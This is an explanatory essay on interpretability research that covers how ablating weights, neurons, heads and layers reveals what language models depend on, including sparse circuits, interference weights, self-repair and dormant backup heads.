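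Even so, the original positions are not random. Liu and colleagues measured the kurtosis of the activations in Llama 2 7B, a statistic that is about 3 for a bell curve and higher when a few values are extreme. It exceeded 200 in many layers before a random rotation and was close to 3 in every layer afterward. If training were equally likely to end at any rotation, the original model would look like the rotated ones, and it doesn't. One possible reason is that common training algorithms adjust each parameter on its own scale, so they don't treat all rotations alike. Researchers may therefore be able to learn something about how a model was trained from the positions in its residual stream, even though the model could compute the same function with different ones.

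### The same training with a different seed

Symmetries change a model's parameters and leave its behaviour identical. Retraining the model from a different random seed, which sets its starting numbers, also gives different parameters, but the behaviour is only similar. The retrained models usually reach about the same loss, although two models with equal loss can still make different predictions about particular words.

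Their neurons are much less alike. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) compared every pair of neurons across five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds, using 100 million tokens of text. Only 1 to 5 percent were "universal", meaning they consistently activated on the same inputs as their counterparts in other models.

Reordering and rescaling neurons can't explain why most of them had no close match. Gurnee and colleagues compared every possible pair, so the order of the neurons didn't matter, and they measured similarity by correlation, which ignores positive rescaling. The models might still share a good deal that this comparison misses, because one model could do with a single neuron what another does with several. But an explanation that names a particular neuron will usually not apply to a model that differs only in its seed.

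The few universal neurons mostly have clear interpretations, and some have recognisable roles, such as switching off an attention head or making the model more or less certain of its next token. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that such neurons tend to stay universal, particularly in the deeper layers. Removing them significantly affected the models' predictions.

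### Why neurons are less arbitrary than positions

An interpretability researcher could accept everything above about rotation but object that it doesn't apply to neurons. The function f acts on each neuron separately, so it matters which quantities the model feeds into it. Suppose two ReLU neurons receive the inputs 1 and −1. Their outputs are 1 and 0. If we first rotate the inputs with the two-number rotation, they become 0 and 1.41. ReLU leaves both unchanged, and rotating back gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, so the rotation has changed the function.

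Compression engineers run into the same restriction. *GyRot* (2026) notes that rotations can't always be merged into the weights where there are nonlinear operations, so some have to be applied while the model runs. QuaRot computes the neuron activations in each MLP block as usual, then mixes them with an extra Hadamard step, which the down_proj weights undo. This second rotation would spread the super weight in Llama-7B over all 45 million entries of its matrix, at about w/6,700 each, but the model would still compute the original neurons just before the rotation.

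Neurons remain identifiable after they are reordered or rescaled, but a general rotation of the residual stream mixes its coordinates together. Attention blocks contain both kinds of unit. Each head is a definite unit because it turns its own scores into fractions. The individual numbers in its value vectors are arbitrary, because the model only multiplies them by more weights, and those weights can be changed to undo any reversible mixing. Queries and keys fall in between, because Llama models alter them according to each token's place in the text, which rules out most ways of mixing them beforehand.

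This suggests that the super weight result for Llama-7B is better stated as the model depending on what neuron 7003 adds to the residual stream, which is true of every rotated version. After a rotation of the stream, zeroing a single weight no longer removes the critical connection, but setting the neuron's activation to zero would presumably ruin the model just as before.

A neuron can be a definite unit and still have several meanings. ReLU acts on these polysemantic neurons as it does on any others, which is one reason some researchers try to learn a model's components instead of assuming that the components are its neurons.

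## Testing weights one at a time

One way to learn which weights a model depends on would be to set each of them to zero in turn, keep the others frozen, and record what changes. For a large model this is far too expensive. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, gives the model's size as 174.6 billion parameters and counts about two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token the model reads. A single test on a million tokens therefore takes

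2 × 174.6 billion × 1 million ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁷ operations,

and testing every parameter takes about 6 × 10²⁸. Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³, so the tests would cost roughly 200,000 times as much as the training did. Reusing the calculations that come before the changed parameter would save only about half.

Even then, the tests would miss weights that matter only in combination, as the critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct do. GPT-3 has about 1.5 × 10²² pairs of parameters, so testing every pair would take nearly 90 billion times as many tests as testing every parameter individually.

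Researchers who study individual weights therefore either estimate the effects of deleting them or use very small models. In both cases they need a way to measure effects that are usually tiny.

### Measuring small effects

The most familiar measure is benchmark accuracy, the share of test questions that a model answers correctly. It is also the least useful one here, because a benchmark is only a sample of the questions someone might have asked. If a model gets 80 percent of 1,000 questions right, the standard error is

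√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013,

or about 1.3 percentage points. Another 1,000 questions of the same kind could easily give 78 or 82 percent. Many benchmarks are smaller than this. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of a coding test with 164 problems, on which a model that solves half has a standard error of 4 points.

Researchers can reduce this noise by giving both versions of a model the same questions and comparing their answers question by question, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. Suppose that deleting a weight turns ten of the 1,000 answers from right to wrong and changes no others. Accuracy falls by one point, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.3 points. If the researcher treats the two scores as separate samples, the standard error is 1.8 points, which is too large to distinguish the drop from noise.

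A model's score can also stay the same when its answers change. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compressed several chatbots with six quantisation methods and tested them on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by 2 percent at most, but up to 13.6 percent of the answers switched between right and wrong. The gains nearly matched the losses, even though a random disturbance ought to spoil a right answer more easily than it fixes a wrong one, because the models were less certain when they were wrong. On one benchmark, Llama 2 70B gave its top answer a probability that was on average 76 percentage points higher than that of its second choice when the top answer was right, but only 43 points higher when it was wrong. One 4-bit method changed 5.0 percent of this model's right answers and 13.2 percent of its wrong ones.

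Next-token loss reveals much smaller effects than accuracy does, but the same change can raise it in one place and lower it in another. In the earlier example with three logits, lowering the score of "basketball" from 14 to 13 raises the loss by 0.24 nats if "basketball" comes next. If "baseball" or "football" comes next, the loss falls by 0.76 nats, because both have become more likely.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far the probabilities have moved, whichever token actually comes next. It is the average change in loss that we would see if the next token turned up with the probabilities that the original model gave it. In the example this is

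0.84 × 0.24 − 0.16 × 0.76 ≈ 0.08 nats.

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the probabilities are the same as before, so effects on different tokens can't cancel out. But it doesn't show whether the predictions got better or worse. To find that out, a researcher needs to measure the change in loss on real text.

A small KL divergence can also make it seem that fewer answers have changed than actually have. Felicio (2026) explains in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* that halving a small disturbance to the logits halves the change in the gap between the top two tokens, but cuts the KL divergence to a quarter. So when the divergence is 100 times smaller, the model's top choice changes only about ten times less often. Felicio tested 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models. The share of top choices that changed was close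 to the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and the median ratio between the two was 1.05.

Researchers usually measure the effect of deleting a single weight with either loss or KL divergence, because deleting one typical weight may well leave every answer on a benchmark unchanged, even though its effect on the model's output probabilities is still measurable.

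### Estimating the effect of a deletion

The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes slightly. Training uses a procedure called backpropagation to compute the gradients for all the weights together, which takes about twice as much computation as running the model. On a million tokens, running GPT-3 and computing all its gradients would take about 10¹⁸ operations. Deleting the parameters one by one would take about 58 billion times as many.

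If the loss changed at a constant rate as a weight w moved to zero, deleting the weight would change the loss by −w × g, where g is the gradient. For a weight of 0.8 and a gradient of −0.01, the estimated change is a rise of 0.008 nats. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) uses this product as an importance score. An advantage of this score is that rescaling a neuron doesn't affect it, because the gradient shrinks by the same factor as the weight grows.

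The score is good at finding fragile weights. In Llama 3.2 3B, zeroing about 1,500 weights with extreme scores brought performance close to zero on most of Datta and colleagues' tests of coding, mathematics and common sense. Zeroing weights chosen by size alone or by gradient alone did less damage.

The same experiment shows that the estimate can be far off. A negative score means that deleting the weight should lower the loss, yet zeroing the weights with the most negative scores also ruined the models. Datta and colleagues zeroed many weights at once, so interactions between weights may explain some of the damage, but the sign of the score clearly did not predict the effect of the deletions.

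Gradient estimates can be wrong because they assume that the output changes at a constant rate. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example in which the output is 1 − e^(−5x) and x is 1. The slope there is only 0.034, so the estimated change in output from setting x to zero is 0.034, but the actual change is 0.993. Here x is an input, but the arithmetic would be the same for a weight.

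Something similar happens in attention heads. When a head already puts nearly all of its attention on one token, a small change to its scores makes almost no difference, while a large change may redirect its attention completely. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found that this made gradient estimates miss important activations. They also found errors when effects cancel out. If a component changes the output by +1.0 along one route through the model and by −0.9 along another, its total effect is 0.1. Overestimating the size of the second effect by 10 percent gives a total of 0.01, which is ten times too small.

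Kramár and colleagues corrected part of the first error by recalculating the attention step exactly. They use the estimates as a filter and run real tests on the components ranked highest. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes the same approach for parameters. Real tests catch components that the estimates wrongly ranked near the top, but not important ones ranked near the bottom. To look for these missed components, Kramár and colleagues test random groups drawn from the rest of the list. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that whether gradient estimates are adequate is still an open problem.

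Gradients have a further drawback in a well-trained model. Training keeps moving the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss, so by the end the average gradient should be close to zero, even for weights that the model needs. Fisher information avoids this by measuring how strongly the output probabilities respond to a small change, in either direction. If a change adds d to the logit of one token, and the model gave that token a probability of p, the estimated KL divergence is

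½ × p × (1 − p) × d².

For "basketball", with p = 0.84 and d = −1, the estimate is 0.07 nats, close to the true value of 0.08. It is less accurate for large changes. If a change raised the logit of "football" from 11 to 16, the estimate would be 0.50 nats, but the true value would be 1.76.

A complete Fisher calculation also covers how the effects of different parameters interact. For GPT-3, this would require a table with about 3 × 10²² entries. Researchers therefore usually keep only one number for each parameter and leave out the interactions, as *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models* (2025) does.

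### Models with very few weights

Exact tests are practical if the model has few enough weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights are exactly zero. In the sparsest ones, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights in use and gradually reduced the number, usually over the first half of training. They trained the models on Python code written by GPT-4 models.

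The zeros also make the model's coordinates less arbitrary than Llama-7B's, because rotating the residual stream would turn most of the zeros into nonzero numbers.

To find out how a model did a particular task, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest set of units, which they call a circuit, that could still do it with all other units held at their average activations. One task was to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Across their tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss.

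One circuit yielded a testable prediction. The model has to close a nested list with two brackets and a simple list with one. According to the circuit, the model determines nesting depth by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal. Long lists did make the full model close nested lists with too few brackets, and they caused the same error in dense models of similar ability.

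Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and use as dense models of comparable ability. Making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but also reduces its ability. Making it larger while keeping it sparse improves the trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. This was still a challenge in November 2026, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Gao and colleagues conclude that it won't be feasible to train interpretable versions of the most capable models this way.

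As a possible way around this, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model. When they changed the unit that tracked the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A test on a second task showed a weaker effect. These preliminary results suggest that the two models represent some things in related ways.

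### Circuits that work differently from the model

A small circuit may do a task differently from the model it came from, in which case it is unfaithful to the model. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and reproduced the main result, although the advantage of sparse models was less consistent on one of three tasks. Drori then looked for signs that the circuits were unfaithful.

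One test used a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when rita went to the woods," the circuit had to produce "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. Ordinary stories don't follow this rule, so there is no reason for a model to have learned it. The search still found a circuit of about 30 units that got more than 95 percent of cases right. This circuit was only slightly harder to find than the one for the real task of choosing "he" or "she," which took about ten units.

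Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the pronoun refers to the first person named. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman. A circuit could get these right by choosing the pronoun that matched the gender of the first name, or the one that didn't match the gender of the second. Many of the searches found circuits that used the second name, and these failed almost completely when both people had the same gender. The full model was right on 81 percent of such sentences, so it can't have been relying on the second method.

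Drori blames the search, not the sparse training. As one commenter on the post pointed out, a search that can switch off thousands of units may find a combination of removals whose effects happen to cancel out. Drori also set the unwanted units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used their average activations, and thinks averages might have given larger but more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits aren't fully faithful by a stricter standard, which requires that replacing the supposedly irrelevant units' activations with other realistic ones does no harm.

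### A written rule for each weight

Deleting one weight and leaving the rest unchanged avoids this difficulty, because the experimenter doesn't search for a convenient set of deletions. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) did this with weights sampled from the MLP blocks of four small models. Two were sparse, one from Gao and colleagues and one from Drori. The other two were dense. One was a counterpart to Drori's sparse model with the same architecture, and the other was Pythia-70m, an open-weight model trained on general text.

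They set each weight to zero in turn, ran the model over a body of text, and calculated the KL divergence at every token. They then took the tokens with the largest effects, enough to account for 90 percent of the total, along with the eight tokens on either side of each. They gave these passages to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, and asked it to write a short Python function that returns true wherever the weight matters. For one weight in Gao's model, for example, the function returns true when the current token is "import" or "from".

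The language model wrote 100 candidate rules for each weight, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested them by putting the weight back in some places and not in others. Suppose that deleting the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010 nats. If it is back in place only where the rule holds, and the loss is then 0.0001 nats above normal, the rule accounts for most of the effect:

recovery = 1 − 0.0001 / 0.0010 = 0.9.

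The experimenters also tried the reverse, with the weight in place only where the rule does not hold. If the loss is now 0.0009 nats above normal, then

inverse = 1 − 0.0009 / 0.0010 = 0.1.

A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. Its score is the smaller of its recovery and one minus its inverse, so the rule in this example scores 0.9. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75. The "import" and "from" rule had a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0, and deleting the weight it describes changed the loss by 0.00042 nats.

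A rule that holds for every token would get a perfect score without explaining anything, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim reject any rule that holds for more than half of the tokens. This limit also keeps random rules below the passing score, since they should score no more than about 0.5. For example, a rule that picks out a random 40 percent of tokens should have a recovery of about 0.4, and its inverse about 0.6, for a score of 0.4.

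The best of 100 rules may still fit quirks of the text it was based on. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore divided the text into 12 slices, chose each rule on the first, and tested it on the others. Their strictest measure, the robust rate, required a rule's average score over ten new slices to pass the threshold reliably. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed at each stage.

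| Model | Same text (%) | One new slice (%) | Robust rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The last column matters most because a single new slice was too easy a test. Of the weights that passed it, about half of the sparse ones and most of the dense ones failed the robust test. An earlier version of the work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gave the rates for one new slice, which were 17 to 35 percent for the sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for the dense ones. The later paper's abstract gives 12 to 31 percent for the sparse models, which matches none of the columns.

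The rates also depend on which language model writes the rules. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim repeated the analysis with three other rule-writing models, the share of weights that passed differed by up to 30 percentage points, although the four models being tested stayed in the same order. So the claim that sparse models have more interpretable weights is better supported than any particular percentage.

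Some of the gap between sparse and dense models may arise because dense weights have effects too small to measure well, rather than because their roles are less clear. Rules for very weak weights are hard to test because noise obscures their effects. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights whose deletion changed the loss by at least 0.0001 nats had robust rules. The dense models had few weights with effects that large, and the sample from Pythia-70m contained none.

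Two examples show how much detail rules can add. One neuron in Gao's model responds to numbers, and the rules for its nine nonzero incoming weights distinguish between numbers with one, two and three digits. A neuron in Drori's sparse model responds to verbs of speech such as "whispered" and "announced". Some of its incoming weights raise its activation at these verbs, while others lower it at verbs such as "thought" and "believed". Someone who looked only at the neuron's activations would see the total of these contributions, not each one separately.

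Failure to find a rule for a weight may reflect the limits of the rules allowed. One weight in Gao's model helps to prevent a string from closing too early. When rules could refer only to the current token, the best one scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When rules could also refer to the preceding eight tokens, the score rose to 0.83. Rules of this kind could not easily express a fact such as "the sentence is about a person", so a weight that depended on such a fact would count as uninterpretable.

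Even a perfect rule describes only when a weight matters. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim state explicitly that it doesn't explain what the weight computes. The rule for the "import" and "from" weight doesn't specify which next tokens the weight makes more likely, or how the neuron it feeds contributes to the prediction.

### Large weights that only do harm

Researchers can also calculate the direct effect of one meaningful unit on another, even if no single parameter connects them. For example, a model stores a list of numbers for "IN" as an input token and another for "utions" as a possible output. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives a virtual weight, which is the amount that "IN" as the current token adds directly to the logit of "utions".

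Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, calculated all the virtual weights of a one-layer transformer they had trained at Anthropic. They replaced its neurons with 4,096 learned units that were easier to interpret, and added a separate correction for the resulting error. The original model has 2.9 million parameters, but the expanded version has about 331 million virtual weights because each pair of connected units has its own weight.

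The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It stores 256 numbers for each token as an input and another 256 for each as an output, about 2.1 million parameters in total. These parameters determine nearly 17 million virtual weights, the direct links from one token to another, so training can't set every link independently. Making some links useful gives others values that serve no purpose. Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

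Their main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model reads in pieces. After "IN", it should predict "E". Three routes contribute to the logits. The current token gives its highest score to "Mrs", attention to "ely", and the MLP block to "ATION". The model still predicts "E" because only "E" gets a fairly high score from all three.

The largest virtual weight among the direct links from "IN" to the logits is the one to "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so on that text the weight can only make predictions worse, by moving probability towards a wrong token.

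The model can have such a large harmful weight because the weight has very little effect on its output. Turner and colleagues measure a weight's effectiveness with the Fisher estimate of KL divergence, averaged over about 537 million tokens. Suppose a virtual weight adds 2 to a token's logit. The formula gives 0.5 nats if the token's probability was one half, but only 0.00002 nats if it was one in 100,000. Other contributions keep the logit of "utions" so low after "IN" that raising it hardly matters. This weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

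Effectiveness doesn't measure whether a weight's effect is good or bad, so Turner and colleagues use helpfulness, which is the average rise in loss when they remove the weight. If the loss falls, the weight is harmful. Helpfulness takes a lot of compute to measure, because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, and it can take a billion tokens to establish which effect is larger.

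Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness removes "utions" from the top and moves "E" up to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often than "E" does. But some large virtual weights are helpful. One learned unit responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights raise the logits of Chinese punctuation and of fragments of Chinese characters. Sorting these weights by effectiveness hardly changes their order.

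Across the whole model, the most effective weights were helpful. In each type of connection that Turner and colleagues sampled, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times more effective than any harmful one. Below these top weights, helpful and harmful weights were mixed, so you couldn't tell them apart by effectiveness.

Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective. The intact model had a loss of 3.38 nats on new text.

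| Virtual weights removed (%) | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45 | 0.0001 |
| 70 | 0.011 |
| 85 | 0.070 |

Removing the virtual weights in order of size did much more damage. But even the better method didn't leave a model that anyone could interpret. Keeping 15 percent of the virtual weights still left about 50 million, or 17 times the number of original parameters. At 1 percent, roughly the number of original parameters, the model performed badly.

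A better measure would probably not solve this. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6 percent helped on average and about 13 percent had no effect. If the sample is representative, this single-layer model has more than 150 million helpful virtual weights. Many of these help so little that the sign of their effect is uncertain. About 2.4 percent of all virtual weights would account for 90 percent of the total help, but that is still some 8 million weights. Turner and colleagues suspect that a different choice of units would need fewer connections.

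Gao argues in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that weight-sparse training is a straightforward way to rule out interference weights, but at a "terrible cost" because the models are very expensive to train.

### An edit that no parameter can make

In an ordinary model, nobody can delete a virtual weight by editing a parameter. Imagine a model with a residual stream of only one number. Two input tokens store the numbers 1 and 2, and two output tokens store 3 and 5. Multiplying them gives four virtual weights:

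| | Output storing 3 | Output storing 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Input storing 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Input storing 2 | 6 | 10 |

A researcher cannot remove the 5 alone by changing the four parameters. To turn it into zero, the researcher has to set either the first input's number or the second output's number to zero. The first choice also removes the 3, and the second also removes the 10.

Having 256 numbers for each token gives more freedom, but generally not enough to change one link alone. In the token-to-token table of Turner's model, all 4,096 rows are mixtures of the same 256 patterns. Setting one entry to zero without changing the other 17 million or so would generally require a 257th pattern, and the residual stream has room for only 256. Editing the numbers for "IN" would also affect its links to other outputs, and editing the numbers for "utions" would also affect its links from other inputs.

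Turner and colleagues can remove the link from "IN" to "utions" only because their expanded version stores every virtual weight separately. The result shows how that calculation depends on one of its terms, but it doesn't identify which parameter an engineer should change to improve the model. It also isn't evidence that training went wrong, since the harmful link may be a side effect of many useful ones.

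The size of a virtual weight is therefore a poor guide to whether it matters, and so is knowing exactly what it does. We know how much "IN" raises the logit of "utions", but the model's predictions hardly depend on that weight. For the weight with the "import" and "from" rule, we know where deleting it would worsen the predictions, but we would still have to trace its effect through the rest of the model to learn what it contributes.

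## Removing a part whose work other parts take over

If a researcher sets one part of a model to zero and all the answers stay the same, the part may have been doing nothing, which is true of many parts. It may also have been doing important work that other parts took over once it was gone.

### Two rocks and one bottle

Removal experiments rely on a theory of causation that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1973. In this theory, event E causally depends on event C if E happens when C does and would not have happened without it. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that interpretability researchers take the theory for granted and often overlook two of its problems.

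Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment, each hard enough to break it alone. The bottle would have broken even if one of them hadn't thrown, so by Lewis's test the breaking depends on neither throw. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The same thing could happen in a model if each of two neurons can drive a third close to its maximum on its own. Removing either one barely lowers the third neuron's activation, so someone who tests them one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

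James Woodward's definition of a direct cause works better for the bottle example, because it lets the experimenter hold Billy's throw fixed at "no throw" while varying Suzy's. But the experimenter has to know about Billy to do this.

In a variant called preemption, Suzy's rock hits the bottle first and Billy's passes through the space where the bottle used to be. Only Suzy's rock breaks the bottle, but without it, Billy's would have. A backup component in a model is like Billy's rock, because it contributes little until another component fails.

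Mueller wrote in 2024 that researchers had found preemption in large language models but not yet simultaneous overdetermination. When several components support the same answer, their contributions usually add up, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect. The four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which another group described in 2025, may be an exception, because the model works almost normally until all four are removed. But the removals don't show whether all four were doing the job in the intact model or some were backups.

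### The hiker and the boulder

Lewis also counted C as a cause of E if a chain of dependences connects them, even if E doesn't itself depend on C. This rule creates the other problem. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who notices it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder, and the survival depends on the ducking. But the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived if it had stayed where it was. Philosophers call this a failure of transitivity in counterfactual dependence. Lewis's rule still makes the boulder a cause of the hiker's survival, which seems wrong.

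Neuron A may strongly affect neuron B, and B may strongly affect the model's answer, while A hardly affects the answer. This can happen if A also triggers something that cancels B's effect. A is certain to affect the answer strongly if it can give B any value that B might take and if it influences the answer only through B. Neurons rarely meet these conditions, because thousands of others operate alongside them.

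A researcher who measures only the final answer can therefore miss the steps that lead to it. Pythia-70m, for example, can continue a numbered list. An earlier analysis traced this ability partly to a learned unit in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but found nothing that fed into this unit. Mueller repeated the analysis, measuring the unit's own activation instead of the final answer, and found several earlier stages. Some units detected particular numbers, later ones detected lists of numbers, and still later ones detected increasing sequences. However, this approach also finds units of doubtful relevance, such as some that respond to numbers inside citations.

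### Self-repair

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind measured how much of a removed part's work the rest of a language model takes over. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured the importance of each attention block in two ways. Its direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. Its total effect is the amount by which that logit falls when they remove the block's output and let all the later layers respond. (They removed the output by swapping in the block's output from other prompts, which wipes out its support for this particular answer.)

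McGrath and colleagues found that in most layers, the total effect of removing a block was smaller than its direct effect, even though removal takes away the block's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. On one prompt, when they removed the attention block in layer 18, the attention block in layer 20 contributed much more than before. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

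Late MLP blocks compensated in a different way. When an attention block in the intact model raises the logit of the leading answer, late MLP blocks often respond by lowering it. When that attention block was removed, they lowered it less. At the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, the two kinds of compensation together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

One earlier explanation for self-repair was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a model and so might lead it to develop backups for them. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so self-repair in this model must have another cause.

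McGrath and colleagues had removed whole attention blocks and used only factual prompts. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from several models on a broad sample of text. They define self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect that the model makes up for. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

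Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. On some tokens, self-repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. An average such as 70 percent therefore can't be used to correct the measured effect of an individual removal.

Some of this compensation comes from the last normalisation step, which brings the token's list to a standard size just before the model computes its logits. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, relative to the average token, and a head contributes 0.5 of it. If removing the head shortens the list slightly, so that normalisation now makes everything 2 percent larger, the new logit is

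(15 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 14.79.

The logit has fallen by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, and they treat this as a rough figure. (Their introduction gives it as possibly 30 percent of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.)

How much normalisation compensates also depends on how the researcher removes the head. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, setting its output to zero caused this enlargement every time, while swapping in an output from other text caused it on 91 percent of the tokens. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value to a model, with no reason to expect it to be neutral. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change what zero means, which was the earlier argument for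 using zero, but that doesn't make zero a natural value for later layers.

Rushing and Nanda also traced some of the repair to small numbers of neurons that had been cancelling part of the removed head's output and cancelled less after the head was removed. These neurons varied from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten repairers on more than 16 percent of the tokens they examined. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that the repair was purposeful, but came to suspect that much of it is a by-product of other mechanisms.

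Later work supports the idea that cancellation is normal in many language models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven families of models. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for contributions that point in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites. In five of the families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the average was about −0.2, so each layer tended to undo part of what the previous one had written. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

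If a researcher removes a layer in such a model, the correction to its output presumably shrinks too, which would look like repair. This can't be the whole explanation, because researchers first documented backup heads in GPT-2, one of the two model families without this pattern.

### Dormant backups

The best-studied backups help GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Researchers had identified three heads, called name movers, that help the model output "Mary", and eight backup name movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that the intact model gives the correct name a logit 2.57 higher than the other name's. Removing all three name movers lowers this margin only to 2.29, because the backups' combined contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68.

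To check that the backups were responsible, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while freezing the backups at the outputs they had in the intact model. This eliminated another 0.57 of the margin. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be impossible to tell apart from a useless component while the rest of the model is intact. The two can have the same activation and the same gradient, and removing either can have no effect. Neither better measurements of individual components nor gradient estimates would help tell them apart.

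Their solution is to remove the main components, the name movers, first. For every other head, they measure the effect of removing it from the intact model and from the model without the name movers, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. If we pick one documented backup and one other head at random, this ranking puts the backup higher 94 percent of the time. The best method that used only the intact model did so 67 percent of the time, and guessing would do so 50 percent of the time.

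To test whether any damage would bring out the same backup heads, Gong and colleagues removed 16 other sets of three heads, chosen to do about as much damage as removing the name movers. The ranking then did no better than guessing, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

Rushing and Nanda had suggested that several heads may be able to do the same job. The earliest would do it and leave a signal in the residual stream, and a later head would act only if that signal was missing. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to copy names. But heads that continue repeated text don't seem to have such backups, so the account can't cover everything.

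The evidence for dormant backups in other models is weaker. Gong and colleagues tested eight more models, from six families, looking for heads that help to continue repeated text. Adding the heads their method selected to an incomplete circuit worked better than adding random heads in all eight models, but it worked better than a stricter control, adding the next most obvious heads for the task, in only five. In a separate set of twelve tests, their ranking of heads agreed only weakly with direct measurements of repair, with an average rank correlation of about 0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They could compare their ranking with a documented list of backups only in GPT-2 small.

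### Removing whole layers

Some models can lose entire layers and still pass tests. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) looked for the block of consecutive layers that changed the direction of the residual stream least. They deleted that block, connected the layers on either side, and in most experiments retrained the model briefly to reduce the mismatch between them.

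Researchers removed layers from several language models and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. Scores stayed nearly flat until about half of the layers were gone in the Llama 2 models, 35 percent in Mistral 7B, 25 percent in Phi-2 and 20 percent in the Qwen models. Removing more layers made scores drop sharply to the level of guessing.

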